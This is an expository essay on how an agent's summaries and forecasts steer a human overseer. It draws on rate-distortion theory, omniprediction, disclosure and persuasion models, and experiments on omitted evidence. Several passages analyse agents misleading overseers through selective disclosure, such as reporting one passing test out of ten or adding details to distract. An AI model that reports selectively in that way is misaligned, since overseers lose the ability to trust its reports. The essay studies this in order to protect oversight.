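Rate-distortion theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded, is the general theory of summaries that lose something. Its central formula gives the fewest bits that will keep the average loss within a chosen limit:

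*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *Z*), subject to E[*d*(*X*, *Z*)] ≤ *D*

Here *X* is the full situation and *Z* is the summary. *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the average number of bits of information the summary carries about the situation. The function *d* gives the loss from receiving a particular summary in a particular situation, E stands for the average, and *D* is the largest average loss the designer will accept. The minimum is over every possible way of summarising.

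The choice of *d* reflects the reader's aims. Engineers who compress photographs often set *d* to the difference between the original and the restored picture, but Dubois and colleagues point out that it need not measure how well anyone can restore the source. Walsh sets it to the reader's regret, which is how much worse her action turns out than the best one. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, set it to how far a learning system falls short of the best performance. In each case somebody chooses *d* before the calculation starts. If only the nut-allergic diner's mistakes count and the canteen accepts none, *R*(0) is 1 bit per dish, and it rises to 2 bits if the other diner's mistakes count too.

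With only one bit, the canteen has to weigh the diners against each other. Let *w* be the weight on the nut-allergic diner's mistakes and 1 − *w* the weight on the other's, with each diner's mistakes again counted equally. The nut label then has an average loss of (1 − *w*)/2, the milk label *w*/2, and the other two labels 1/4. All four tie at *w* = 1/2. Above that the nut label is best, and below it the milk label is, so whoever sets *w* chooses the label. *Argus* proposes choosing the compression with the lowest average loss over the decisions likely to come up later, with an allowance for the effort of reading. This rule is reasonable, but somebody has to estimate the expected mix of decisions, which plays the same role as *w*.

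*R*(*D*) is a lower limit that a readable summary may not reach. If the canteen encoded a very long menu all at once, still using one bit per dish, each diner could in theory be right about 89 per cent of the time, but would need a computer to decode the menu. The nut-allergic diner would still prefer the plain nut label, which is always right for her.

When *d* matches the reader's own payoffs, a low average loss gives her some protection. Walsh proves that if the average loss is at most *ε*, the probability that the best action leads by at least *γ* and she still chooses wrongly is at most *ε*/*γ*. With an average loss of 1 point, she makes a mistake that loses her 10 points or more at most a tenth of the time. This somewhat supports the view that steering does the least harm in close decisions, where it is strongest.

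### When a canonical summary exists

These results answer the question for readers who may value anything at all. If a summary has at least two possible messages but fewer messages than there are situations, it must fail to separate some pair of situations. A reader whose payoffs depend only on which of those two is true would do better with a different summary of the same length that separates them. So no summary of that length is best for every possible reader. A canonical summary in this strict sense must have room to distinguish every situation. It can be shorter than the source only where the source repeats itself or contains details that could not matter to any reader, like the order of the coin tosses.

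The condition is easier to meet for a limited group of readers. A canonical summary exists whenever the summary can be long enough to distinguish every pair of situations in which any of them would act differently. One bit per dish is enough for a canteen full of people who are allergic only to nuts, and two bits are enough if some are allergic to milk. Such a summary also has neutrality of effect compared with the full source, because each reader makes the decision she would have made after reading all of it. At shorter lengths, a canonical summary exists only if the same summary is best for each reader, for instance because their payoffs differ only in scale. There usually isn't one if the readers disagree about which losses matter most.

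The same reasoning applies when only one person will read the summary. If the agent does not know her weights, it has to write for every set of weights she might have, as if each belonged to a different reader. If it can narrow these down, perhaps by asking her before it writes, it has fewer possible readers to serve with the same number of words.

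## Forecasts for readers whose aims are unknown

The proof that no short summary is best for everyone assumed that readers want to know different things. But often they want to know the same thing, such as whether it will freeze tonight, and differ only in how much it matters to them. In that case, a probability is the best candidate for a summary that doesn't reflect anyone's values.

### One number for two growers

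Two fruit growers each have a crop worth 100, which a frost would destroy. The first can protect hers with covers for 10, while the second would need to hire heaters for 40. An agent tells both that the chance of frost tonight is 30 per cent, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 30. The first grower should therefore pay for protection and the second should not. A grower should protect her crop when the cost of protection divided by the possible loss is less than the probability of frost.

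Suppose the agent reports "low risk" instead, and both growers take this as advice to do nothing. That suits the second grower, but the first now has an expected loss of 30 when she could have paid 10 to protect her crop. If the agent reports "high risk" and both protect their crops, the second pays 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. To choose a label, the agent has to decide how much risk is worth acting on, and the answer is different for each grower.

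*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) explains why the number works for both. If an event has probability *p*, a reader who takes action *t* has an expected loss of *p*ℓ(1, *t*) + (1 − *p*)ℓ(0, *t*), where ℓ(1, *t*) is her loss if the event happens and ℓ(0, *t*) is her loss if it doesn't. She knows both losses, so she only needs *p* from the agent. The correct probability of a single yes-or-no event is therefore a canonical summary for all readers whose losses depend only on that event and who have no evidence of their own.

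### Calibration

Frost forecasts are *calibrated* if frost comes on about 30 per cent of the nights with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Checking this takes many nights, because a single night shows only whether there was frost, not how probable it was. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, describe two guarantees that perfect calibration gives any reader who treats the forecasts as correct probabilities. Her average loss will be what the forecasts led her to expect, and no other way of acting on the forecasts alone would have given her a lower average loss.

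Calibrated forecasts may still contain little information. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a forecaster who always gives an event's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all nights are clear and, independently, half are calm. The chance of frost is 90 per cent on clear, calm nights and 10 per cent on all others, so frost occurs on 30 per cent of nights overall. The table compares four calibrated agents that use different facts.

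| Facts the agent uses | Its forecasts | First grower's average loss | Second grower's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% every night | 10 | 30 |
| Sky | 50% if clear, 10% if cloudy | 10 | 25 |
| Wind | 50% if calm, 10% if windy | 10 | 25 |
| Both | 90% if clear and calm, otherwise 10% | 10 | 17.5 |

The agent that uses both facts is at least as good as the others for each grower, though only the second grower gains from it. The two agents in the middle rows are equally good for her on average, but on a clear, windy night one forecasts 50 per cent, so she hires heaters, and the other forecasts 10 per cent, so she doesn't. An honest, calibrated probability can therefore steer a reader too, because it depends on which facts the agent used. In this example the agent can avoid the problem by using both.

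### One predictor for many losses

An agent with hundreds of facts usually can't work out the exact probability that they imply. In 2021 Gopalan and colleagues therefore asked for something weaker, which they called an *omnipredictor*. This is a single predictor whose forecasts each reader can adapt afterwards to her own loss function, as long as it belongs to some broad class. A predictor *f* is an omnipredictor for a class *L* of loss functions and a class *C* of rules, with error *δ*, if every ℓ in *L* has a function *k* such that

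ℓ(*k* ∘ *f*) ≤ min ℓ(*c*) + *δ*, with the minimum over all *c* in *C*.

Here ℓ( ) is the average loss. Each *c* is a rule that goes straight from the facts to an action, such as "protect on clear nights". The function *k* is a rule that turns a forecast into an action, such as "protect if the forecast is above 40 per cent", and the reader can apply it without looking at the data again. One of the paper's examples is a prediction of whether someone has an infectious disease. People may have to use the same prediction to decide whether he can go for a stroll and whether he can work in a nursing home, where a mistake would be much worse.

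The researchers built omnipredictors from *multicalibration*, an idea from work on fairness. Forecasts can be calibrated overall but too high for one group and too low for another. Multicalibration requires them to be calibrated within each of many groups. In the paper's version, the rules in *C* take the place of the groups. Among cases with the same forecast, the covariance between any rule's output and the outcome must be at most a small number *α*.

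This is enough because, among cases with the same forecast, the rule's output is almost unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the reader's loss function is convex, meaning that the loss from an average action is never greater than the average loss from the separate actions. She then gains almost nothing by varying her action as the rule suggests instead of taking the rule's average action every time. The best single action for all these cases is the one that suits the forecast, so following the forecast is nearly as good as following any rule in *C*. If her loss changes by at most *B* for each unit of change in her action, the error is at most 2*αB*.

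The agent that always forecasts 30 per cent fails this test if *C* includes "protect on clear nights", because frost occurs on more than 30 per cent of clear nights. The second grower would lose 25 on average by following that rule and 30 by following the forecast.

The guarantee compares the forecasts only with the rules in *C*. Suppose *C* contains every rule that looks at either the sky or the wind, but none that looks at both. The best sky rule is then as good as the best wind rule, so the agent that uses only the sky and the agent that uses only the wind are both omnipredictors with no error for any loss function. Yet they lead the second grower to different decisions on a clear, windy night, and she still loses 25 on average when she could lose 17.5. An omnipredictor is therefore not necessarily a canonical summary, and whoever chooses *C* decides how good it has to be. *Multigroup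 Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that an omnipredictor remains one if its forecasts move towards the true probabilities.

### U-calibration

In *U-Calibration* (2023), Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues ask how to grade a forecaster who does not know what readers will do with the forecasts. The usual method is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

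Kleinberg and colleagues use a betting example to show that a forecaster with a good Brier score can still harm some readers, and the same numbers work for the growers. Suppose frost comes on half of all nights, and a forecaster always says either 0 or 100 per cent, with each forecast right four times out of five. The average Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent every night. The second grower also does better with this forecaster, losing 30 on average instead of the 40 she would lose by protecting her crop every night, as a constant forecast of 50 per cent would lead her to do. But the first grower, who could have used her covers every night for 10, now leaves her crop uncovered whenever the forecast is 0. Frost comes on a fifth of those nights, and her average loss rises to 15. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded scoring rule protects every reader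 from this.

Their solution is to grade the forecaster by the reader who does worst. The *U-calibration error* over *T* rounds is

UCal = max over ℓ of [Σ ℓ(*p*ₜ, *x*ₜ) − Σ ℓ(*β*, *x*ₜ)],

where *p*ₜ is the forecast in round *t*, *x*ₜ is the outcome, and *β* is how often the event happened overall. The maximum is over all scoring rules that range between −1 and 1 and are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Any reader's losses can be turned into a proper scoring rule, so the maximum covers every reader whose payoffs stay within those limits. Readers like the growers, who act when the forecast passes some threshold, are nearly enough to test with. The worst of them accounts for at least half of the error.

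Low calibration error guarantees low U-calibration error but is harder to achieve. For the worst sequence of outcomes, any forecasting method's calibration error over *T* rounds grows at least as fast as *T*^0.528. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that keeps the expected U-calibration error to at most a constant times √*T*. A reader's maximum expected loss per round, compared with acting on *β* every time, then shrinks as 1/√*T*, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces it to a tenth. The standard guarantee for a reader who learns from the outcomes by herself shrinks at the same rate.

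The guarantee is modest because it compares the forecaster with someone who forecasts *β* every time. A forecaster could have no U-calibration error and still be no more useful than a table of past frequencies. The forecasts also have to be partly random, since an opponent who could predict each one could always arrange the opposite outcome. Chance may therefore determine what a reader does when the forecast is close to her threshold.

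### Results from 2025 and 2026

Early omnipredictors needed far more data than a predictor for one known reader. To get within *ε* of the best rule, one early method needed a number of examples proportional to 1/*ε*^10, compared with 1/*ε*² for a single loss function. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) almost eliminates the difference for loss functions that change gradually. Its method uses a weaker form of calibration that checks only errors that could affect some reader's decision.

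The predictor can also be simple. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a yes-or-no event, one weighted sum of the facts can be converted into a probability that serves readers with many different losses. For every loss function in a broad family, acting on this probability can match the best rule based on a weighted sum, even if that rule uses different weights. An earlier method combined about 1/*ε*² of these sums. The proof shows that a suitable sum exists but gives no generally fast way to find it.

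*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) gives a less encouraging result for a forecaster who sees some facts before each round and has to compete with rules that use those facts. Even against two very simple rules, no forecaster can do well for all bounded proper losses, because some reader will lose at least *T*/12 more than with one of the rules. The difficulty arises because readers' thresholds could be anywhere. If the forecaster knows that the losses belong to some finite list, an error of roughly √*T* is possible again.

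Checking a forecaster is also difficult. Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2025 that, in general, no finite number of past forecasts and outcomes is enough to estimate how much miscalibration could harm the worst-affected reader. The task becomes manageable if the forecasts are compared only with simple corrections of them, such as those that never reverse the order of two forecasts.

### What a forecast leaves out

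Somebody has to choose which event to forecast, and that choice steers the reader much as choosing which consideration to mention does. Suppose an agent asks an overseer whether to release a software update. It could tell her that there is a 2 per cent chance of an outage, or a 60 per cent chance that at least one customer will complain. Both forecasts could be calibrated, but she might approve the update after the first and delay it after the second.

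A summary could include forecasts of everything that matters, but it would get long. Six yes-or-no events can turn out in 64 combinations, so giving the probability of every combination takes 63 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. Giving each event's probability separately takes only six numbers, but they don't show which events tend to happen together. If each of two servers has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. The difference matters to an overseer who can manage with one server but not with none.

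More possible outcomes also require more data. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give a method that needs about (1/*ε*)^(*k*+1) examples for *k* possible outcomes. If *ε* is 0.1, that is roughly a thousand examples for two outcomes and a million for five, ignoring constant factors. They note that any method relying on full calibration, as theirs does, needs exponentially more data as *k* grows.

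Forecasts of amounts have a similar problem. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who sells an item for $1 and must decide how much to stock when the wholesale price changes daily. One more unit is worth buying if the chance of selling it is greater than its wholesale price in dollars. At 50 cents the retailer should stock the median demand, and at 10 cents enough to meet demand nine times out of ten. Until she knows the price, no single number is enough, and the whole distribution of demand may have no short description. If losses change gradually, about 1/*ε* numbers are enough to choose nearly the best action. If the losses are also convex, as the retailer's are, about 1/*ε*^(2/3) are enough. Again ignoring minor factors, when *ε* is 0.001 this reduces the list from about 1,000 numbers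 to about 100, which is still too many for most people to read.

These guarantees also assume a reader who trusts the forecast and takes the best action given it. The growers can do that because they know what their crops and their protection are worth. An overseer who has never considered what risk of an outage she would accept has nothing to compare the 2 per cent with. She may also know something that the agent doesn't. A grower who hears "50 per cent" and notices a strong wind needs to know whether the forecast already accounts for the wind, and she can't tell from the number alone. The overseer also can't assume that an agent's forecasts are calibrated, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the evidence on language models as mixed.

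A forecast could replace nearly the whole summary when a decision depends on one clearly defined event that happens often enough for people to check the forecasts. Petrov's decision depended on one event, whether the missiles were real, but nobody had a record of past attacks to calibrate against. In the flood-defence example, only protection in the worst floods is close to a single event, such as water coming over the wall in the next 50 years. Cost, building time and upkeep are amounts, which the agent could give as calibrated ranges. The number of homes lost may not be uncertain, and somebody has to decide which species count before anyone can forecast the effect on wildlife. Good forecasts would make several of the six entries more reliable, but the agent would still have to choose which three to show.

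## What a well-meaning adviser should leave out

The agent's choice of what to show would matter less if the overseer could work out what it had left out. Economists argue that she sometimes can, because a sceptical reader assumes that anything omitted is unfavourable.

### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, two American economists, each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose sellers have products whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A seller can prove the quality to a buyer, who pays whatever she expects the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, she would expect 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their proof. She would then expect 2 from the quiet sellers, who have a 1, 2 or 3, so the seller with a 3 would show his proof too. That would lower her expectation to 1.5, and the seller with a 2 would do the same. Only the seller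 with a 1 gains nothing by showing proof, so the buyer can infer that a quiet seller has a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Similarly, if an overseer knows that an agent wants her approval and could have reported a safety test, she can infer from its silence that the test went badly.

The unravelling argument assumes, among other things, that the sender can prove any true claim. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes how unravelling fails when the reader doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that he has none. For example, an agent that doesn't mention a test may never have run it.

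The reader also has to respond to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers with only a few possible actions, a limit that can allow information to be withheld. Suppose the buyer faces a fixed price and buys whenever she expects a quality of at least 3. If all the sellers keep quiet, she expects exactly 3 and buys, so no seller gains by revealing their quality. An overseer who can only say yes or no is in a similar position.

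Finally, the reader has to know which option the sender prefers. If the agent in the flood-defence example leaves out wildlife, the overseer can't tell which plan is better for wildlife, because the agent has no preferred plan. Knowing how the agent chooses what to show helps only a little. If she knows it shows the three largest items, and she sees +4, −4 and +3, she can infer that each missing item is worth at most 3 points either way, but the missing items could still add up to anything from −9 to +9.

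The argument fails under a length limit even when all these assumptions hold. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model from Milgrom's 1981 paper in which a sender has *N* pieces of evidence but can show at most *K*. When *K* is smaller than *N*, the sender cannot reveal everything and can show the *K* most favourable pieces. If *K* stays fixed while *N* grows, the reader eventually learns almost nothing.

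Suppose a software update is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one passes any given test 80 per cent of the time and a faulty one 50 per cent. If the agent ran a single test and reports a pass, the overseer can be 62 per cent sure that the update is sound. If it ran ten tests and has room to report only one, it will have a pass to report 99.9 per cent of the time even when the update is faulty. A reported pass then leaves her confidence at about 50 per cent, however sceptical she is. She can't treat the agent's silence about the other nine tests as a sign that they failed, because it had no room to report them.

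Milgrom's sender wants the reader to think as highly of the product as possible, but the sender in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) mostly shares the reader's aims and may pass on one true fact. Suppose she would like the reader to be slightly more careful about a disease than he would choose to be. If she knows many facts, one of them is probably very close to the truth, but she is tempted to pick something a little more alarming. He expects this and discounts what he hears, which tempts her to go further, and she ends up sending one of the most extreme facts she has. His discount is right on average, so she gains nothing, and both of them lose because extreme facts are a less precise guide. If she can commit to a rule beforehand, her best choice for common distributions of facts is the neutral rule of sending the most representative one, however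 much their preferences differ.

### The cost of sending everything

An agent could avoid the length limit by handing over the full source. The overseer would then choose what to skip. If the flood report has six chapters and she reads three, she has chosen one of 20 possible sets of three. She knows how much each consideration matters to her, so she may choose better than the agent would. But she has to choose before she knows what the chapters contain, and their order and length will probably affect her choice.

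Economists study such readers with the theory of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims developed. A rationally inattentive person attends to information only when she expects it to improve her decision enough to justify the effort. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives such a reader a well-meaning adviser. Before he knows the facts, he chooses a rule for what he will reveal in each situation. She knows the rule and decides how much of the information to take in. Both want her decision to suit the facts, but he disregards the effort she must make to absorb the information.

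They prove that revealing everything is best for every such decision only if there is a single issue, meaning that the decision-maker only has to tell two situations apart. In that case, withholding information can only leave her knowing less. When there are several issues, she also chooses which to learn about, and she may choose one that takes less effort over one that matters more. The adviser can sometimes improve her decision by leaving out some information so that she pays attention to the rest. This may also apply in courts, since other economists have constructed examples in which a jury makes fewer errors when the judge excludes some of the evidence.

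### The teacher and the exam

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) use a simple case in *Optimal Attention Management* to show what the adviser should withhold. A teacher prepares a student for an exam on statements that are true, false or uncertain. The student can answer each with any number from −1 to 1, and she loses the square of her distance from the right answer, which is 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for uncertain. If the exam has 90 statements, 30 of each kind, and she learns nothing, she answers 0 every time and loses 60 marks.

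Her beliefs about a statement are three probabilities, one for each kind. Learning costs her *κ* (kappa) times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after. She will bother to tell two of the teacher's messages apart only if

(difference between her answers)² ≥ *κ* × (distance between her beliefs)².

If the teacher reveals everything, each message makes the student certain. The squared distance between any two certain beliefs is 2, so telling true from uncertain takes as much effort as telling true from false. Telling true from false changes her answer by 2, which is worth the effort if *κ* is at most 2. Telling true from uncertain changes it by only 1, which is worth the effort only if *κ* is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, she stops learning which statements are uncertain. She sorts all 90 into "not false" and "not true", with half the uncertain ones in each group, and loses 20 marks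 by answering 2/3 for the first group and −2/3 for the second.

The teacher can do better by *downplaying*. He mixes five true and five false statements with the 30 uncertain ones and describes all 40 as "probably uncertain". The student is then three-quarters sure that a statement described this way is uncertain. The squared distance between her beliefs and certainty that the statement is true is only about 1.34. Her answer still changes by 1, because the five true and five false statements balance out, so the distinction is now worth learning if *κ* is no more than about 0.74. She gets 80 statements exactly right and loses one mark on each of the other ten.

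When attention takes more effort, the teacher has to mix in more of the definite statements to keep the student interested. At a *κ* of 1, downplaying would lose about 22 marks, which is worse than revealing everything. *Exaggerating* works better. The teacher groups all the uncertain statements with the false ones and describes them as "not true". The student answers 1 to the true statements and −1/2 to the other 60, losing a quarter of a mark on each, or 15 in total. She makes more mistakes than with downplaying, but they are smaller.

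| Student's attention cost *κ* | Best policy for the teacher | Marks lost | Marks lost if he reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Reveal everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | Downplay ten definite statements | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | Call the uncertain statements "not true" | 15 | 20 |
| More than 2 | None helps | 60 | 60 |

With equal numbers of each kind, the switch from downplaying to exaggerating comes at a *κ* of about 0.86. When *κ* is between 1.5 and 2, the teacher also has to put some uncertain statements with the true ones.

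Neither policy deceives the student, because she knows the rule and the descriptions are accurate, but the teacher still steers her. At a *κ* of 1, he could equally have grouped the uncertain statements with the true ones and called them "not false". She would again lose 15 marks, but she would answer 1/2 to the uncertain statements instead of −1/2. He cares only about her marks, so he has no reason to prefer either policy.

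Withholding details makes her worse off by her own reckoning. In the second row of the table, she gains ten marks but puts in extra effort that she values at nearly 18. The same holds for any reader who counts her own effort, because with the full source she could have ignored those details herself. An adviser might still be right to withhold something when the decision affects a whole town and the overseer would rather not read the report. Withholding is harder to justify if it takes attention away from other decisions that matter as much.

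### Details or an executive summary

In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) ask whether an adviser should give the boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary". In their main model, the boss says yes or no, and understanding the adviser's message takes effort. When the two share the same aims, the adviser should withhold details about the extreme cases, where the right answer is clear and a mistake would be serious, and give full details about the close ones. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that this makes the boss pay closer attention to cases with medium stakes.

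Suppose approving one project would gain 10 and approving another would gain 4. If the adviser reports these figures, the reader may read carefully about the first project but not the second. If he just says "approve" for both, she expects approval to gain about 7 on average, so she has more reason to pay attention when the message concerns the smaller project. However, the adviser can't reduce every case to a recommendation because she would sometimes ignore it, as Bloedel and Segal (2021) point out in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*.

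The result depends on attention being an effort that the reader can avoid. Bloedel and Segal show that if she instead has a fixed amount of attention, the adviser should always reveal everything, because she will use it where it improves her decision most, which is what he wants too. So an overseer who has set aside an hour for one decision may be better off with the full file, while one who would rather be doing something else may decide better with a summary.

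A long, detailed report doesn't prove good faith. In the same model, an adviser with different aims may add details to distract the reader, so that she makes mistakes that suit him. Even an adviser who shares her aims is tempted to exaggerate the stakes to get her attention. If he can't commit to a rule, she learns to discount what he says, and he can convey at most whether to say yes or no.

### A few labels for many situations

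Sometimes an institution decides how much an adviser can say. A bank's loan officer may have to reduce everything she has learned about a borrower to one of a few grades. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) cites a survey of the fifty largest American banks, where the median number of grades for acceptable loans was five.

A standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full result. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wins the most convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of all defendants,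 even though she knows how the investigation works.

Aybas and Turkel allow the sender only *k* messages. She first compresses all the possible situations into *k* composite ones, then chooses her messages as if those were the only situations. In one class of examples, she wants the reader to take any action other than a safe default. If she has too few messages to rule out the default, she gives them to the most likely situations, and rarer ones get no message of their own. An extra message can increase her payoff by at most 2/(*k* − 1) times what she already gets, so a fourth message can at most double it and a 22nd can add at most 10 per cent.

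A sender with several matters to report may also do better by combining them. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) considers a firm whose projects are equally likely to be good or bad. Investors approve a project if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good, and the firm has time to send only one message, with two possible values, per pair of projects. The firm can get 2/7 of all its projects approved by discussing one project from each pair, or 1/3 by giving each pair a joint verdict. An agent that sums up two tasks in one sentence could do the same.

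### What the models assume about readers

A well-meaning adviser can do harm if he misjudges how hard the reader finds it to pay attention. Suppose the teacher downplays ten statements because he thinks the student's *κ* is 0.74. If it is really 0.5, she loses ten marks she would have kept if he had revealed everything. If it is really 1, she again stops learning which statements are uncertain, and the mixing makes it harder to tell true from false, so she loses about 32 marks instead of 20. The exam at least has right answers, whereas an overseer's best choice may depend on weights the agent doesn't know.

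These readers care only about how useful information is and how much effort it takes to absorb. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) study people with other concerns. They find that someone who struggles with temptation may be better off not knowing what he is missing, and that a recommendation alone is best for someone who dislikes information but needs it to decide.

Most of the models also assume that the reader knows the adviser's rule and allows for it perfectly. Real readers may take what they see at face value, and Farina and colleagues found people too trusting of selected evidence. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of the evidence has the value 9 and the rest has the value 4, so the true average is 5. If two opposed advocates present equal numbers of 9s and 4s, a reader who averages what she sees gets 6.5, even though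 every item is true and both sides had equal room.

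## Experiments on missing and rearranged information

Psychologists and economists have tested whether real readers correct for information they are not shown, usually by giving students small tasks with a right answer.

### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". A group of 93 college students looked at it and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned all three groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

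If the students had allowed for the cuts, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems." *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers.

| Cause | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
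| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| *Correct figure for "all other"* | | *47%* | *61%* |

The students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems" with the first short tree, and 28 per cent with the second. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. A driver would therefore check the battery first after reading one tree and the starting system first after reading the other, although neither tree contains a false statement.

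In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a short tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An agent that knows of six ways a software update could go wrong but lists only three may therefore make the update look safer, as well as drawing attention to those three.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that people underestimated the causes missing from a tree mainly because those causes did not come to mind. Unclear categories made the problem worse, because people could count a missing cause under one of the branches they saw. The paper also tested whether answers like the students' could be a reasonable inference, since someone who trusts a tree's designer to include the important causes can infer that the missing ones are rare. It varied how credible the story behind the tree was. People had clear expectations about what a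 credible tree would contain, but these accounted for none of the underestimate. This suggests that readers would make much the same mistake with a summariser they had no reason to trust.

Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Slovic and a colleague counted articles about causes of death in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. When students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated the deaths from 41 causes, their mistakes closely followed the coverage. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease actually killed about 15 times as many. But Slovic and colleagues point out that the papers may have been printing what readers already considered important.

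### One side of a lawsuit

Students shown a short fault tree could easily overlook the missing information. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) made it obvious that information was missing. They gave 137 San Jose State University students six simplified court cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed during a routine visit to the staff.

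Some students read the background and one side's arguments, while others read both sides. They then guessed how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would find for the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly reminded the students who had read only one side that the jurors knew more than they did. The arguments also contained no new facts, so a student could have predicted much of the other side's case from the background.

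Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, while those who had read only the defendant's expected 9.5. Students who had read both expected 11.3. In another version, 203 students watched actors playing lawyers speak for nearly four minutes each on two of the cases. The gap between the one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

The students also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number. Those who had heard one side gave narrower ranges than those who had heard both (10.4 votes wide against 11.1 in the first version), so they were slightly more confident, although their guesses were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that confidence depends on how well the evidence fits together, and evidence from one side usually fits together better than evidence from both. If so, an overseer can't rely on her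 own doubts to detect a one-sided summary.

The gap was largest in cases where the jurors were almost evenly split and both sides had persuasive arguments. With only six cases, this is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the arithmetic of the flood-defence example, where the choice of considerations matters most when the totals are close.

That example also assumed that mentioning a point in favour of plan A always helps plan A, but real readers don't always respond that way. People who receive weak evidence for a prediction can consider it less likely than people who receive no evidence, a finding that Brown University (2011) calls the *weak evidence effect*. The psychologists who found it, Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow, used examples such as a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid car. The effect may occur because readers judge the prediction by the small tax credit and stop thinking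 about other reasons to buy a hybrid, such as the price of petrol. An agent that adds plan A's one-point advantage for wildlife to its summary, to be thorough, could therefore make A look weaker.

Conversely, Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it easier to imagine and so make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. They describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, came to regret telling the public about hypothetical risks of contamination.

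### Numbers that stay hidden

Arguments are hard to score, so the economist Benjamin Enke used numbers instead in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. They saw one number first and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess and hid most of the others.

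Suppose someone sees 130 and guesses "above". The computer then shows 110, 130 and 150 and hides the other two numbers. The four visible numbers average 130. But each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate for each is 70. The right answer is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70)/6, which is 110. Participants had to answer questions about how the computer chose what to show before they could start the experiment.

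Enke compared these participants with a control group who saw the same information, but with a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Participants who had to supply the missing numbers themselves gave estimates that leaned towards their first guess.

The average combines two kinds of reader. Among participants who followed a consistent rule, 87 per cent either got the answer exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers completely. A group's typical error may therefore be a poor guide to a particular overseer, who may correct fully for what an agent leaves out or not at all.

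Enke then tested whether people found the correction too difficult or didn't think of it. In one version, the computer showed four numbers at random and left out four more, so participants had no biased selection to correct for. If the visible numbers averaged 130 and the missing ones could be expected to average 100, the answer was 115. Many participants still averaged only the numbers they saw.

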